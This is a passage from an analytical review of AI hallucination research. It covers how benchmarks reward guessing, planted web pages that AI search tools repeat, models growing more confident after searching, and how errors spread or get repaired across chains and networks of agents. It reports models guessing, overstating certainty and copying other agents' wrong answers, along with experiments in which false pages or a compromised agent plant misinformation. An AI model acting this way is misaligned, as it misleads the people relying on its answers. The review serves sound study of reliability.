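| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

Artificial Analysis gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November article but says that only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher. If Astra's accuracy was at least 65%, it answered at most about 21 in 100 questions wrongly. That is still a lot, but far fewer than readers would expect if they mistook the 59% figure for an error rate.

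Gemini 4 Carbon guesses less than Claude Opus 5.5, so it gives about 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about seven fewer right ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 60% as much harm as a right answer does good. For an agent that can look elsewhere when a service declines to answer, a wrong answer usually does much more harm than that. An agent that can easily check each answer might prefer Opus.

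When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed this habit partly on earlier benchmarks, arguing that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the laboratories that train them, for attempting every question. At that time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on its difficult questions. The positive net scores of the 2026 models are a clear improvement, particularly since the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

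Providers can report much lower hallucination rates for their own models. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4% (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. GPT-6 Astra's 50% on AA-Omniscience is compatible with the 2% because the tests differ, so an agent's developer can't compare two services by their hallucination rates without knowing what each rate counts.

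AA-Omniscience tests recall, so its rates don't measure errors in answers written after a search. A model that guesses in the test seems likely to also guess after a failed search, but the test doesn't measure this.

### False pages and faithful answers

A successful search can also lead to a false answer. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week. The tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers planted.

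Competition from accurate pages may explain the difference. Nobody else has written about an invented concept, so a search for its name can return only the planted pages, but a false claim about a familiar subject has to outrank every accurate page on it. If this is right, questions about new or obscure things, such as a small company or a recently coined term, are the most vulnerable to planted pages. Agents probably ask many such questions, because searching is least useful for subjects that appeared often in a model's training data.

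AI tools can also rely on planted false pages over accurate ones. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, invented a brand and gave it an official website with a page of frequently asked questions. A false "investigation" of the brand then appeared on the blogging site Medium. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, five tools (Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) relied on the Medium article over the official page and repeated the article's invented founder and location. Another model repeated none of the false details but also never used the official website. The test involved one brand with no reputation, so an established company's own pages might have done better.

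Citations show where such claims come from if someone opens them. A journalist named Germain published a blog post falsely claiming he was a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and both ChatGPT and Google repeated it. Gizmodo notes that ChatGPT linked to the blog post and to several follow-ups, including Germain's own post about the experiment. An agent that opened only the first link would have found full support for the claim, and would have had to open the others to learn that it was a prank.

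Reputable sources can also contain AI-generated errors. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that a publication by the consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. An answer service that accurately cites such a document passes on its errors under a well-known firm's name.

Biased pages are more common than planted ones. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles still get cited* covers 232,000 citations from six AI search platforms, collected between December 2025 and February 2026 in answers to questions about which software to buy. About 11% led to "best of" lists whose publishers were promoting their own products. The share was about 3.6% for ChatGPT and about 10% for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. Such a list may be a bad basis for a recommendation even if every statement in it is true.

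These cases don't show how often bad pages cause wrong answers. The errors Oumi found in 9% of overviews, for instance, could come mostly from false pages or mostly from Gemini misreading true ones. More careful reading by the service would fix only the misreadings.

### More confident after searching

A caller could use a service's stated confidence to decide which answers to check if that confidence fell whenever the evidence was poor. Xuan and colleagues found in a pilot study that searching made a small model express more confidence in its wrong answers, while running code made it express less.

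The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after further training in its use. For search, they took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. For code, the model could write and run programs to solve problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. The researchers then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that they were comparing the same questions.

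| Test | Tool | Accuracy: no tool / tool / tool and training | Confidence when wrong: no tool / tool / tool and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 0.879 / 0.901 / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 0.859 / 0.911 / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 0.968 / 0.915 / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 0.968 / 0.904 / 0.879 |
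| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 0.971 / 0.913 / 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the model can detect the problem. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the results tend to share words with the query. The model may then mistake getting results for evidence that its answer is right. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. It also compared search on trivia with code on mathematics, so the type of question could account for part of the difference.

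Search accounts for only part of the rise in confidence. On Natural Questions, adding the search tool raised confidence in wrong answers by 0.022, and training raised it by another 0.047. On HotpotQA, the two steps raised it by about the same amount. The training rewarded correct answers and gave no credit for admitting doubt, much the same incentive that Artificial Analysis blames for guessing. The reported statistical test for search compares the model without tools to the trained model, so it can't separate the effects of search and training.

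The team's results only partly support its description of the effect of search as a "marked deterioration in calibration". Search raised accuracy on Natural Questions by almost 28 points, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model without tools was about 88% confident overall, as it was on its wrong answers, its gap was roughly 72 points, compared with a measured 53 for the trained search agent. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 67 points without tools, compared with a measured 70 after training. By this estimate, the search agent was a better source on Natural Questions than the model alone, but its wrong answers were harder to spot.

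The trained search agent's confidence was still nearly useless to a caller. Its Brier score on Natural Questions was 0.519, about twice as bad as the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% confidence every time. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The code results need the same caution, because the trained agent's confidence in wrong answers fell only to between 0.87 and 0.89, and it was wrong about four times in five on the AIME problems.

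In the live-search experiment, confidence also barely responded to the evidence. When the same 3-billion-parameter model moved from the old Wikipedia copy to the live web, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 35% to 76%, and its calibration gap shrank from 61 points to 21. Adding each gap to the matching accuracy gives an average confidence of about 96% with the old copy and 97% with the live web, so calibration improved only because more of the model's answers were right.

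Newer models may be better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. On SimpleQA Verified with the Wikipedia copy, the Qwen3 model did so in 87% of pairs of right and wrong answers, compared with 70% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A caller could use the Qwen3 model's confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, even though the scores were still too high.

The evidence on frontier models is thinner. Xuan and colleagues cite two 2025 benchmarks for web-browsing agents, including OpenAI's BrowseComp. In both, agents with tools had larger calibration errors than models alone. Both benchmarks test search, so they don't show whether code has the opposite effect on large models. A guide that the EBU and BBC published with their news study lists an "over-confident tone" among the faults of AI assistants, but gives no figure for how common it is. The pilot study covers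 only the confidence that a model states when asked, on short-answer questions. A research report with 50 claims would need a separate confidence figure for each, because one overall rating could hide the few that the service guessed.

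## Do errors grow or shrink as answers pass from one AI to the next?

When one AI system gives another a wrong answer, the second may repeat it, build on it or fix it. A common calculation suggests that errors can only accumulate. If a task has ten steps and each is 95% reliable, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no step repairs an earlier error. If failures cluster in hard tasks, more than 60% of tasks will get through without one. Repair makes a bigger difference. Suppose each step spoils a share *a* of the correct claims it receives and repairs a share *b* of the wrong ones. If a share *w* of the claims is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

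*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*a*

The share of wrong claims, *w*, stops changing when a step spoils as many claims as it repairs. If each step spoils a fraction *a* of correct claims and repairs a fraction *b* of wrong ones, this happens at *w* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 5% and *b* at 20%, the limit is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The table shows the share of wrong claims when each step spoils 5% of the correct ones.

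| Steps | No errors at the start, no repair | No errors at the start, 20% repaired | 40% wrong at the start, 20% repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 28% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 21% |

The last two columns describe the same agents. Errors grow if the first answer had few and shrink if it had many, so they can grow in one study and shrink in another even if the agents are equally good. Real agents won't have constant rates, though. An error that has already got past two agents is probably harder than average for the third to notice.

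### How often agents repair errors

An error doesn't always ruin a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors seems not to have helped, but task difficulty may affect these comparisons because agents may be more likely both to recover and to succeed on easy tasks.

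A model can also notice an error without fixing it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied five models that either reviewed their own answers or debated in groups of three. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of revised answers were wrong. Most revisions replaced one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions in debate were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

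GPT-4.1 revised about 21% of its answers from one round to the next, and 16% of the revisions were right. Correct revisions therefore made up about 3% of all answers. A rough estimate of the repair rate is 6% of wrong answers, far below the 20% in the example above.

A very small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 42% to 33%. It started with about as many wrong answers as GPT-4.1, so the starting point can't explain the difference between the two models. Only 6% of the Llama model's revisions were right. The fall is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that fewer than 2% of revisions changed a right answer, since accuracy falls only when right answers are lost. The scoring program may have been unable to read some of the model's later answers.

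Getting a model to point out errors more often may not help either. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models explicitly rejected a wrong claim more often when researchers labelled it as coming from a user or a tool rather than the model's own reasoning. Final answers did not become more accurate, partly because the models often reached the right answer even when they didn't point out the error.

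### How a false number turns into prose

Developers worry most about chains in which each agent rewrites the last one's work. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false numbers in a chain of four agents that answered 140 questions about company accounts. A Researcher extracted figures from the filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios from the Researcher's text, a Writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Singh and Pawar changed two or three numbers per question just after the Researcher had finished, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. None of the later agents could open the filings.

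One example of this process starts with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the result as well reasoned. The 8.3% rise implies that the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so costs had actually fallen by 4%.

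A program with the filing can compare $71.2 billion to the true number directly. To check the 8.3%, it needs both years' costs and has to redo the division. "Cost headwinds" contains no number, so the program would first have to work out which figure the phrase is based on.

Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on each agent's text. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to any documents. The other was a simple matching program that compared the numbers in the text with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original text.

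| Text examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the matching program | Flagged by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o could judge only whether a number looked plausible. Singh and Pawar don't report how often it flagged true numbers, so it may have caught some errors simply because it flagged many numbers. Qwen3.5, the best of the other models they tried, caught 87% of the errors in the Researcher's text. It caught nearly all the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts, which can be badly wrong and still look normal for a large company.

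Neither detector flagged 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text. Singh and Pawar say that these errors survived undetected, but a detector also finds nothing if the Writer left out the false number. So 23.7% is an upper limit on the share of errors that survived undetected.

### Checks at each handover

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it without checks, with a check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handovers. The checks compared numbers with reference values, and those at the handovers also passed corrections to the next agent. The table shows how many of the planted errors remained in each agent's text.

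| Text examined | No checks | Checks at each handover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Even without checks, more than a third of the false numbers disappeared. Most of these were lost when the Writer condensed the analysis, presumably because it left out many figures. The count seems to rely on matching numbers, so it would miss a false conclusion that remained after its number was dropped. The name "Snowball" is slightly misleading, because the planted errors became fewer along the chain, although those that remained became harder to recognise.

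Checks at the handovers cut the survival rate of planted errors to 16.2%, and the share of reports free of them rose from 18.6% to 68.6%. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the next agent removed the false number without inserting the right one, so some reports had gaps. The checks also had access to the right values, which an agent in ordinary use would have to find first.

The check after the last agent left 58.4% of errors in place, an improvement of only 2.3 points. It could only flag errors, and nothing in the chain could act on the flags, so the 2.3 points are probably variation between runs. Singh and Pawar conclude that checking at the end is too late, but they didn't test a final check that sent the report back for correction. Such a check might have removed many of the errors, since the matching program in the earlier experiment still flagged 67.1% of errors in the Reviewer's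 text.

### Why the escape rates don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also calculate an "escape rate" for each handover, the share of planted errors that the check there missed. The rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives 10.6%, the share of errors that should get past all three checks.

The 10.6% differs from the 23.7% mainly because the two numbers are for different experiments. The 23.7% comes from the first chain, which had no checks between agents, and counts errors that two detectors missed in its final text. The 10.6% is a prediction for the chain with checks.

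The prediction is also wrong for that chain. All three checks missed 23.1% of errors, which is close to 23.7% only by coincidence, and 16.2% remained in the final text. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" rewritten as "71.2B". A more basic problem is that the multiplication assumes each check misses errors independently. The first check missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only five of them. They would have caught about 48 if the misses were independent. A feature that makes a number hard for one check to match, such as an unusual unit, probably makes it hard for the next check too.

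The later escape rates also make late checks look worse than they were, because Singh and Pawar divide by all 346 errors at every handover, including errors no longer in the text. The three checks flagged roughly 78%, 74% and 44% of the false numbers still present. The last check was clearly weaker, but it missed roughly 56% of them, far fewer than nine in ten.

An early check still makes sense, because raw numbers are the easiest thing to compare with a source. The case for checking only at that point is weaker, because the gap between the chains with and without checks grew from 22 points after the Analyst to 41 after the Writer. Some of that growth may be a delayed effect of the first check's corrections.

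### A falling error score and blander text

Unlike the experiments with planted numbers, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that the models made themselves. It tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Answers with fewer false claims should be more accurate, so the two measures can't both closely match how true the answers are.

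To calculate the score, a program splits an answer into claims and matches each one to the most similar statement in a list of reference facts. It combines that similarity with an AI judge's verdict and averages over the claims. Safe sentences that resemble a textbook will score well, while a true but unusual detail may have no close match in the list, so an agent can improve the score by deleting it.

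The results suggest that this matters. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35.2% of the changes as corrections. Another 19.4% were false claims that had merely become weaker, 11.4% were deletions, and 3.8% were correct claims that an agent had damaged or removed. The chains also had the best hallucination score of the four methods compared, but the lowest accuracy:

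| Method | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 0.417 | 0.792 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 0.398 | 0.801 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.352 | 0.815 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.272 | 0.769 |

The pattern recurred when the three models ran in different orders. The order with the worst final hallucination score, 0.338, had the highest accuracy, 0.791. The score still carries some information, because it agrees with accuracy across topics. Answers about photosynthesis did best on both measures, and answers about black holes did worst. But a lower score at the end of a chain is weak evidence that the answer became more accurate.

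The main experiment also can't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first and Llama 3 always wrote third, since Llama's average score matches the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places. In the runs with other orders where GPT-5.3 wrote last, its answers scored 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. So passing the answer along probably lowered the score by about 0.09, and using Llama as the last model accounts for most of the remaining drop.

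### Networks in which agents repeat each other

In a network, a claim can return to the agent that first made it and appear to have support from other agents. A companion paper, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), tested six agents on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The agents read their neighbours' previous answers before writing new ones. In some runs, one compromised agent planted false claims in the first round. In others, the system that verified claims was biased towards accepting unsupported ones. The table gives the share of false or unsupported claims.

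| Round | No attack | One agent plants false claims | Biased verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6% | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |

Errors nearly doubled when someone planted errors in the network, but otherwise stayed rare. The paper gives a different figure elsewhere for the network without attacks, 1.8%, so its small differences don't mean much. The growth under attack is far larger than that discrepancy.

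How the agents were connected also affected how far false claims spread. Under attack, 9.1% of claims were false or unsupported when the agents formed a ring, 12.6% when every agent read every other, and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. The rate also rose with the number of agents, from 9.4% with three to 15.7% with twelve, although a larger group could in principle have supplied more corrections. Agents built on similar models may also share errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

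Jamshidi tested a defence that verified claims externally, gave less weight to agents with many errors, and excluded the worst ones. It reduced the rate under attack from 11.8% to 7.2%, and verification was its most effective part. But the benefit depended on the verifier's accuracy. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of the verifier's verdicts, the rate rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. With 40% altered, the rate was 14.2%, worse than with no defence.

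### Team structure and the 17-fold figure

Many systems are teams led by an orchestrator, rather than chains or networks of equals. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several team structures with single agents on six kinds of task, using matched computing budgets. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with an orchestrator.

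These numbers can't be ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed about 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that if agents on separate subtasks err independently, a team of *n* agents is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested had at most four agents.

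The 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents generated. Kim and colleagues also give the ratio of failure rates, which is only between about 1.1 and 1.3. Once they controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification measure had no significant relationship with performance.

The failure rates below are calculated from the published success rates. The independent agents worked alone, and a final step combined their outputs without comparing them.

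| Task | One agent | Team with orchestrator | Independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 65% | 37% | 45% |
| Web research | 68% | 68% | 79% |
| Office tasks | 37% | 38% | 44% |
| Software repair | 48% | 49% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 66% | 72% | 65% |
| Planning in a game | 43% | 72% | 83% |

Teams did much better than one agent at financial analysis, where agents could look into filings, news and operations separately. They did much worse at planning, where each step depends on the one before. The orchestrator beat the independent agents on five of the six tasks. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator with catching errors before it combines the results, but it also divides up the work, so its advantage may not come from checking alone.

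### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they track different errors. Singh and Pawar count only the errors they planted, so their total can fall along the chain but can hardly rise, and the study doesn't show how many new errors the agents made. Jamshidi and colleagues score whatever the models write, starting from a fairly poor first answer that leaves a lot to fix. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because a random shift of 15% to 40% needn't look plausible to a model, whereas a model's own mistake already looked plausible to it, and perhaps would to similar models.

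Access to sources also matters. The later agents in Singh and Pawar's chain could not open the filings, so they had almost no way to correct a false number. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, agents could search filings themselves, and teams failed less often than single agents.

Agents can copy another agent's error even when they have the evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five sets of questions, giving an agent the evidence for each question and comparing its answers with and without another agent's answer in view. In 2,667 cases the agent answered correctly from the evidence alone, but the other agent's message made it answer wrongly in 297 of them, or 11.1%. In the worst combination of model and question set, the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 reversals examined, the agent had adopted the exact wrong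 answer from the message.

In terms of the formula, these reversals are mostly failures to repair. The message was wrong in 90% of the reversals where the records show whether it was right, and the second agent passed the error on when it could have corrected it. A more accurate first agent led to fewer reversals because it sent fewer wrong messages, but its errors could still replace correct answers.

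Discarding all messages would be a poor remedy, because they often help when the second agent would otherwise be wrong. Removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points, depending on the question set, while removing a correct one lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. A filter that discards suspect messages therefore improves accuracy only if most of the messages it discards are wrong. Gong and colleagues put the break-even point at about 66% for database queries and about 94% for one set of questions that require facts from several documents.

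## Which step in a chain of agents introduces the errors?

When a research report contains an unsupported sentence, the agent that wrote the report may have invented the claim or faithfully copied it from another agent that invented it. The two faults need different repairs, but the sentence alone doesn't show which one occurred. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such sentences back through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit.

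The three systems divide the work similarly. A searcher fetches web pages and reduces them to copied passages (snippets) or short summaries. A researcher turns this material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report for the orchestrator to edit. The searcher tested in AI-Q is an outside answer service called Tavily, which returns three pages for each query and a written answer summarising them.

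### Judging each agent against its own inputs

The method compares an agent's output only with what that agent received. If the researcher agent accurately repeats a false summary from the searcher, the method attributes the error to the searcher.

For each sentence, an AI judge, GPT-5 mini, looks for every passage in the agent's inputs that supports it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the judge labels it a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge sets aside the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. It then checks whether the sentence has its own citation, and finally whether the sentence's citations cover the passages it needs. The judge stops at the first failure, so each sentence gets only one label.

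Suppose the invented firm's revenue was $4.2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025, and an orchestrator is writing from a researcher's notes. The four types of error would look like this:

| Error type | Researcher's notes | Orchestrator's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | $4.2 billion for 2024, with a link | Revenue was $4.2 billion in 2025 |
| Reliance on uncited input | $3.9 billion for 2025, with no link | Revenue was $3.9 billion in 2025 |
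| Uncited output | $3.9 billion for 2025, with a link to the accounts | The same figure, with no link |
| Insufficient citations | The figure, linked to the accounts, and the reason for the fall, linked to a news story | The figure and the reason, linked only to the accounts |

Only the hallucination changes the content. The other three sentences are true, but a reader can't trace them back to all of the evidence. Under this definition, even a hallucination can be true. In one case, the orchestrator added details that were missing from its inputs, though the study it cited discusses some of them. The study was presumably in the model's training data.

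Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the judge's label matched the human label for 76% of them. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two human annotators, so the task is hard for people too.

### Combining sources with a weak model

The researchers ran the three systems on 20 questions and sampled up to 200 sentences or snippets from each agent.

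| System | Output | Model | Share with a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | Snippets | Tavily | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summaries of several pages | Tavily | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator's text | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
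| MS-Agent | Reporter's draft | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator's text | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator's text | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

The test was easier for the snippets than for the prose. The judge asked only whether the source page supports the snippet, and a copied passage will almost always pass, even if it leaves out the year of a revenue figure. The 3.8% shows that copying is reliable, but not that the passages contain enough context.

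Prose isn't always unreliable either. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had the lowest error rate of all, even though a very small model wrote them. MS-Agent forwarded short pages in full, which may have helped. Tavily's summaries each cover several pages, and the judge found mistakes in 62.0% of their sentences. Some of these may be false alarms, because the judge would count a sentence as a hallucination if it came from a page that Tavily used but did not return.

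The strength of the model also seems to matter. AI-Q's planner reads the same kind of search results as its researcher but runs on GPT-5.2, and the planner's mistake rate was 22.0%. That rate leaves out missing citations, which the planner's design allows, but they can't explain the gap between the two agents because about 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations. Those hallucinations made up 56% of all the researcher's sampled sentences, compared with about 10% for AI-Q's orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues favour the same explanation but point out that they never ran one system with different models in the same role.

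### Where the final report's errors come from

The researchers traced errors back from each sentence in the final reports that its citations did not support. Such sentences were common, as citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They first checked each unsupported sentence against the orchestrator's inputs. If those inputs supported it, the researchers moved back to the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and continued until they found a mistake or reached a source page.

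In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator, 14.8% from the researcher and 0.4% from Tavily's summaries. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors came from the orchestrator and the rest from the reporter. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited its notes by internal labels that mean nothing to a reader. Ordinary software that replaced each label with a web address might fix many of MS-Agent's errors. All of TrajectoryKit's errors came from its orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it.

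The 84.7% partly reflects the order of the search. Tracing starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake, so if a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's link, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is best read as the share of errors in which the orchestrator made a mistake, whether or not an earlier agent had also made one. This helps explain why a researcher with mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences accounts for only 14.8% of the final errors, as does the fact that many of its sentences never reached the report.

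In one case, the error did come from Tavily, whose answer stated that a new US Space Force office would put tracking data into joint databases, though none of the retrieved pages supported this. The researcher repeated the claim with links to two real articles, and the orchestrator summarised it and cited three. Both agents passed their local tests because they had faithfully reported what they received.

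*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step differently, as the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. Given complete agent runs, the best of 13 models found that step in 41.1% of cases. The team had kept only runs on which AI judges disagreed, so typical runs are probably easier. Even so, the result is a good argument for using small local tests like those of Hirsch and colleagues rather than asking a model to read a whole run and identify the responsible step.

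Hirsch and colleagues tested only open systems, because their method needs a full record of what each agent received. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed partial records for five proprietary systems from what their web pages display. In Gemini's and OpenAI's research agents, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on occurred in the first third of the run. This is compatible with the AI-Q result, because false claims can enter early while most broken citations arise in the final writing. The methods also favour different parts of the run. An early error has more later steps to affect, so this count favours the beginning, while the method behind the AI-Q result favours the end.

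### How rewriting damages content

Hirsch and colleagues compare these chains to a game of telephone and cite *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) as evidence that content degrades along the way. That study gave each of 19 models a document and an editing task, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session of the same model was then asked to reverse the edit, so documents never passed between different models. A perfect model would restore the original.

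After two steps, the three best models had lost or altered 3% to 6% of the content. After 20 steps, the average was about 25%. About 80% of the damage came from sudden drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. The best models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so the next agent would see a complete document with some wrong entries. Tasks that involved splitting and merging were harder than local edits, which fits the poor results for summaries of several pages.

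Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test and says production systems can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. Python files lost less than 1% on average, so the 25% isn't a general rate for handovers.

Rewriting can also remove a source's uncertainty without changing its facts. For example, a summary may turn "revenue may have fallen to $3.9 billion" into "revenue fell to $3.9 billion". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

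Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first paraphrase. An instruction to preserve certainty removed the upward bias on the scientific tasks, but about 40% of the rewrites still raised or lowered it. Human annotators agreed only weakly on which of two sentences was more certain, so small differences between models mean little.

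### Passing on passages instead of notes

Hirsch and colleagues separately tried two repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions forbidding it to use uncited information. The other replaced the researchers' notes with snippets from the pages they cited. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
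| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Uncited information forbidden | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

The recall scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so gains of 5 points could easily be chance unless most questions improved. The rise in precision from snippets is somewhat less likely to be chance. The unchanged quality score is less reassuring than it looks, because TrajectoryKit scored about as well as MS-Agent on quality even though its citation recall was 7.1%.

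The new instruction cut sentences with no citation from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but it cut citation errors of all kinds only from 70% to 60%. Some of the added links probably didn't fully support their sentences.

The snippet repair didn't give the orchestrator any new evidence. AI-Q's researchers had always attached the snippets to the end of their notes, and the repair deleted the notes and kept the snippets. If the gain is real, the orchestrator did better without the notes, even though it could already check them against the snippets. A service that returns a written answer with supporting passages may therefore still mislead an agent that relies on the answer. Hirsch and colleagues didn't test whether AI-Q's researchers would also do better without Tavily's summaries.

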